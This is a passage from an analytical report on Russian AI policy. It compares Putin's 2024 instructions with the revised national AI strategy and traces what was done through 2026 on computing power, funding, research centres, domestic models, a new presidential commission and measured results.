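| Put AI ethics and regulation on the BRICS agenda | Promote Russian technology and ethical standards abroad |
| Support universities and fund generative AI research | Research funding and measures to improve AI teaching |

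The decree matches the instructions least closely on the tasks that officials had to finish by 1 March 2024. The accounts of the decree by TASS and by Neznamov and colleagues do not mention archives, libraries, the BRICS agenda or the recommendation to Sberbank on international discussion. Their absence would be expected in a document that runs to 2030. The order to study AI in criminal investigations, which may not belong to the January list, also has no reported counterpart in the decree.

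The decree also covers subjects missing from the reported January orders, especially regulation. Neznamov and colleagues count 28 areas of regulation in the new edition, compared with nine in the old one. Much of this concerns giving developers access to data, mainly by anonymising personal and health records. The January 2023 list had included a request to the AI Alliance for proposals on the same subject. The strategy also calls for removing unjustified legal restrictions on large generative models, defining the limits of their developers' responsibility and creating conditions for training them on large amounts of data.

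### A legal assessment from inside Sberbank

Neznamov and colleagues judge the revision favourably. In their view, it provides for the comprehensive development of AI, with a suitable legal framework and support for developers and users. They see it as part of a "hybrid" approach in which Russia combines laws, ethical codes and technical standards, and contrast this with the European Union's single AI Act. The approach goes back at least to the session of 26 September 2023, whose participants wanted to make Russia a comfortable jurisdiction for developing safe AI.

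Their comparison of the two editions is useful, but their employer, Sberbank, builds GigaChat and would gain directly from easier access to data and clearer limits on its liability. The article also contains evidence that law was not the main problem. In a government-backed survey, the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, before Putin signed the decree. Officials had also not finished the previous round of legal work, a plan for regulating AI and robotics that the government approved in 2020 to run until 2024. By the article's count, they had carried out more than half of its provisions by late 2024, but not all.

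## What was done about the orders, 2024 to 2026

By December 2026 the Russian government had a roadmap for supercomputers, 13 AI research centres and a draft plan for spreading AI through the economy, and Putin had created a commission to oversee the field. Universities were producing more AI graduates than the government had planned for. But computing power was still short, and Putin had issued new versions of several of the January 2024 orders. This may mean officials never carried out the first ones, or that Putin wanted more.

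### Computing power

In January 2024 Putin told the government to increase supercomputer capacity and to set the numbers itself. In April 2025 he gave a milder instruction, to "consider" a national supercomputing centre. The Russian news agency AK&M's *Vladimir Putin instructed the Cabinet of Ministers to consider the creation* (2025) now carries a December date, but insideHPC's *Putin Pushes for Russian National Supercomputing Center* (2025) summarised it on 21 April, so the April date is right.

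Most of the other orders on that list concern manufacturing and new materials. They include a centre for additive technologies (3D printing and similar methods) and robotic laboratories that use AI. Putin may therefore have been thinking about simulating materials at least as much as about language models. The two kinds of work are suited to different machines because they need different levels of numerical precision.

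The government published its roadmap for high-performance computing on 16 March 2026. According to Interfax's *Russian govt approves roadmap for developing supercomputer infrastructure* (2026), the roadmap is mainly meant to set common requirements for computing centres and prepare a strategy for the National Research Computer Network, which links hundreds of universities and research organisations. Officials must also draft a concept for a federal programme on Russian supercomputer software, and universities will change their courses to train more engineers and programmers. The science ministry coordinates the work, according to www1.ru's *Mishustin approved a roadmap for supercomputers*. The other participants are five more ministries, state corporations such as Rosatom, the Kurchatov Institute (a nuclear research centre), Moscow State University and the Academy of Sciences.

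Nearly every item on this roadmap is a document. Neither Interfax nor www1.ru reports a budget, a capacity target or a purchase of machines. www1.ru expects the state to connect existing centres under common standards instead of building new ones. That would help laboratories without their own GPUs, but it would not give the country more GPUs. The most useful item is probably a procedure for giving scientists and key industrial organisations access to shared centres. Putin had asked for an access mechanism in November 2023, and nearly 28 months later officials had yet to write it.

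In *Координация научной повестки в области ИИ в России* (2026), a set of slides on AI research, the economy ministry lists a shortage of computing power and data centres among Russia's problems. It explains that Russia has no chips of its own and has difficulty obtaining them, so scientific discoveries come more slowly than in the rest of the world. Officials rarely volunteer such admissions, so this is good evidence that the January 2024 order had not solved the problem. It is weaker evidence on whether capacity grew, because models need more computing power every year and Russia could have added a good deal and still be short.

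Several of Mishustin's orders in January 2026 addressed the supply of equipment. They aimed to expand the production of Russian computing power and support the electronics industry, according to AK&M's *Mikhail Mishustin instructed to update the communications industry development strategy* (2026). Koposov of Promobit had recommended a similar approach in 2023. The orders are unlikely to produce a competitive AI chip before 2030.

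Putin, meanwhile, talked more and more about electricity. At AI Journey 2025 he said that Russia planned 38 nuclear power units in less than two decades and could put small nuclear plants near data centres, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. A year later he proposed building data centres through public-private partnerships and gave instructions to develop large and small nuclear plants for AI, according to headlines accompanying Kommersant's *Путин выступил на пленарном заседании AI Journey в Москве* (2026). It makes sense for Russia to offer power, since Rosatom can build reactors without American permission. But the economy ministry's complaint was about chips, and a data centre cannot train AI models without GPUs, however much electricity it has.

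Putin had also grown more cautious about scale. In 2023 he asked for a tenfold increase in capacity without discussing the cost. In November 2026 he said that the most advanced models and their giant computing centres required huge new investments, that commercial success was probably not guaranteed, and that the banks lending to such projects were taking a risk. The state news agency Sputnik reported these remarks in *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

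### Money and research centres

The January 2024 list required the government to include support for large generative models in the federal project "Artificial Intelligence". The project moved into the Data Economy national project, which started in January 2025, but this did not settle how Russia would pay for its models. On 10 April 2026 Putin held a meeting on AI at the Kremlin and told the government to develop a funding scheme involving the state, private business and state corporations, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). The plan was also to use resources from the defence sector. The federal project was probably too small, since the government needed a new funding scheme two years later, although the cost of training a leading model had also risen steeply by then.

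There is more to show for the orders on research. The economy ministry counts 13 leading AI research centres in two groups:

| Group | Centres | Period | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second wave | 6 | 2023–2026 | Applied research for industry, cities, health care, transport and logistics |
| Third wave | 7 | 2025–2026 | Fundamental research, including generative models, safety, AI agents and elements of strong AI |

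The third wave fits the January 2024 order to support research on generative AI quite well, since the earlier centres worked on applications. But both periods end in 2026, and in September 2023 Putin had ordered support until 2030, so the government needs to renew the existing centres or choose new ones for the remaining four years.

The same slides describe obstacles unrelated to sanctions. Proposals to make developers certify every AI model, and a 70-day procedure for approving foreigners who take part in Russian AI research, slow the work down. The number of scientists who have stayed in AI research has more than doubled, but the ministry still considers it very small compared with the numbers in the ten main competitor countries. Putin has repeatedly said that regulation should not hold AI back, yet one of his ministries is complaining about other officials' rules.

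### Russian models in 2026

Sberbank presented GigaChat 4 at AI Journey 2026, held from 26 to 28 November. The model can take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, or about 2,000 to 2,500 pages, according to *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* (Chugueva, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Google was already offering a model with the same limit in early 2024, and the length of text a model accepts is a poor measure of how well it reasons. Yandex showed its generative model, Alice AI, at the 2025 exhibition.

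Sberbank also demonstrated what Putin calls the agent economy. An AI agent for the Russian fertiliser company PhosAgro bought 100 tons of a reagent from an agent for an Indian company, Pharcos, for the equivalent of about $323,000. According to Chugueva, the agents negotiated and completed the deal themselves on Sberbank's platform. A single purchase at the bank's own conference is weak evidence of how far adoption has gone.

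Officials disagree about how good the Russian models are. Participants at the AI commission's first meeting in May 2026 placed products from Sberbank and Yandex among the best in the world, according to the Kremlin, which cited no tests. In its slides, the economy ministry divides countries into leaders (only the United States and China), those with their own AI that are trying to catch up, and consumers. It puts Russia in the second group, with India, Japan, South Korea and the EU countries. The ministry's ranking is more believable, and it fits Yakov Partners' count from 2023.

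At the April 2026 meeting, Putin called for domestic foundation models that are "globally competitive" and have "a maximal level of sovereignty" (TASS, *Putin calls for developing domestic competitive AI models*). He said Russian companies should carry out the full cycle of development so that Russian engineers control all of a model's parameters. The January 2024 order was mainly about getting key industries to use models. By 2026 Putin also wanted the models to be under Russian control, and he linked them to security and defence.

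Reports differ on how far this independence should go. www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) describes a development cycle without regard to foreign algorithm libraries. But in TASS's *Russia needs to develop its own LLMs to guarantee its progress*, Putin says that developers in many countries share such libraries and that Russia should make effective use of them. TASS quotes him directly, so its version is safer to rely on. Using shared libraries is also the only practical policy, because Russian developers, like developers elsewhere, rely heavily on foreign open software.

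### A commission and a national plan

At AI Journey 2025, on 19 November, Putin asked for a headquarters to lead the AI industry. The government already had an analytical centre, formally under the digital ministry. *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), a summary by the law firm KKMP, reports that Putin said the centre lacked the administrative resources to manage the field. He wanted a body that could set tasks, get them done and check the results. The headquarters that the government set up in July 2023 was supposed to do much the same.

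Putin included this order among the instructions of 3 January 2026 (No. Pr-22) and created the commission by decree in February, only 14 weeks after the speech. Its co-chairs are Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the Presidential Administration. The members include the ministers of defence, finance, economy and digital development, the head of the FSB security service, and Gref of Sberbank, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026). A body that includes the finance minister has a better chance of getting money for its decisions than one made up of heads of digital transformation. The commission has not met often. It first met on 15 May, and its second meeting, planned for June, took place on 15 July.

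The national plan was one of the commission's first subjects. In November 2025 Putin had asked the government and regional leaders for a plan to introduce generative AI. The January 2026 instruction widened the plan to AI in general, covering the economy, social services and public administration from 2027 to 2030. On 24 November 2026 the government's press service announced that a draft was ready, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Кабмин подготовил проект плана по внедрению искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Part of the draft covers AI agents, which the digital ministry is testing as assistants for civil servants who work with laws, documents and data.

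Two days later Putin proposed approving a national action plan, presumably this one, and updating the national strategy to run to 2036 (quoted in Balakirev, 2026, *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*). The strategy as revised in 2024 runs only to 2030. If the update follows soon, Russia will have new targets alongside those of Decree No. 124 well before anyone can say whether it met the earlier ones.

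Putin has issued a similar series of orders concerning the regions. Around New Year 2025 he told the government to help them use AI in public administration. In November 2025 he said the pace of AI adoption should become the most important indicator in the yearly rating of regions' digital transformation, and the February 2026 decree gave regional leaders until 1 June to set up their own AI commissions. Tatarstan, one of the more ambitious regions, presented an AI programme for 2026–2030 six days after the April meeting. In November 2026 Putin also ordered a digital platform to help small towns and rural settlements draw up standard planning documents. It is due by 1 August 2027, according to Lenta.ru's *Путин сделал одно поручение насчет ИИ* (2026).

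### Measured results

The best-measured result is the number of graduates in AI specialities. Russian universities produced 8,500 in 2025, 20% more than planned, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The revised strategy's target is 15,500 in 2030, up from 3,000 in 2022. Equal yearly increases would have given about 7,700 in 2025, so the universities were ahead of schedule, and growth of about 13% a year would now be enough to reach the target. The graduate count does not show how many graduates can build a model or how many stay in Russia.

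A separate project, Top-AI, trains developers, system architects and researchers at 22 universities and had almost 9,500 students by November 2026. More than 1,000 of the country's around 40,000 schools offered an optional AI course to pupils aged roughly 11 to 17.

It is harder to tell how much organisations use AI. The HSE surveys that found fragmented demand ended in early 2024, so they describe the starting point and cannot show what the January orders changed. *Ilya Nachvin discusses the launch of a large-scale AI development programme* (2026), from Tatarstan's Ministry of Digitalization, cites a global index of AI maturity that ranked Russia only 30th in 2025. The economy ministry considers world AI rankings so far from reality that they are hard to rely on. The objection has some merit, because such indexes often mix very different things, but the ministry is responsible for Russia's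 result and so is not the best judge of them.

In December 2025 Putin told his council on strategic development that new technology was still being introduced too slowly, despite the new national projects, according to Business Magazine's *It Is Important to Fine-Tune the System of Management for Technology Policy* (2025). He was speaking of industrial robots and digital platforms as well as AI.

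### Data, BRICS and China

Putin followed the order on archives and libraries with a similar one for scientific and technical information. After a meeting of his science council in August 2026, he told the government to collect this information centrally and provide it for training Russian foundation models (Tyulyubaeva, 2026, *Путин поручил правительству обеспечить сбор данных для обучения национальных ИИ*). In November he again called for more digitisation of reliable data.

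AI stayed on the BRICS agenda after Russia's year as chair. At their meeting in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the group's leaders adopted a statement on the global governance of AI. Brazil was the chair by then, so Russia can claim only part of the credit. Putin also told the government and Sberbank to develop cooperation with China on AI, in instructions that the Kremlin published on 1 January 2025.

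### Why the orders keep returning

Several subjects have now come up at least twice:

| Subject | Earlier request or order | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Increase capacity and define the parameters (January 2024) | Consider a national centre (April 2025) |
| Access for scientists | Propose a mechanism for access to supercomputers (November 2023) | Create a mechanism for access to software that uses Russian AI (September 2026) |
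| Models | Develop large generative models for key sectors (January 2024) | Create competitive, sovereign foundation models (April 2026) |
| Adoption | Write AI into every national project (January 2023) | Draw up a national plan for 2027–2030 (January 2026) |
| Training data | Develop tools for archive and library datasets (January 2024) | Collect scientific information centrally (September 2026) |
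| Coordination | Government headquarters (July 2023) | Presidential commission (February 2026) |

Putin's remarks are the best evidence that officials had not carried out earlier orders. He asked for a new headquarters because the existing centre could not manage the industry, and less than three weeks later he called progress too slow. In April 2026, according to www1.ru, he told ministers and heads of agencies to stop sending formal replies and to show working AI systems every year. He would hardly have demanded this if the replies had matched what was happening in the ministries. Many of the AI orders since 2023 had asked only for a report by a certain date.

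There is also evidence that the lists build on one another. The seven research centres of the third wave took up fundamental work that the six before them had not covered. The orders to the regions moved from general help to a rating and then to a commission in each region, a reasonable sequence. Few AI agents worked in January 2024, so they hardly figured in policy, and a new order about them does not imply that anyone neglected an old one. A repeated subject proves little by itself, since Putin speaks at AI Journey every year and a list of orders usually follows.

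The first reading fits computing, access and coordination better, and the second fits research and the regions. Models and data fall in between. The difference seems to depend on what the government can do by itself. It can fund a research centre, open university places or create a commission within months, but it cannot make Nvidia sell it GPUs, and it has struggled to get thousands of organisations to change how they work. The access mechanism is the exception, because it mostly requires rules and some money, yet Putin was still asking for one in September 2026. RIA Novosti's *Путин поручил выработать механизм доступа к ИИ для научных работников* (2026) reported that this time the mechanism was to give researchers access to AI software, with a deadline of March 2027.

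If the Kremlin keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish the instructions from AI Journey 2026 in January 2027. They will probably cover the new strategy, data centres and nuclear power.
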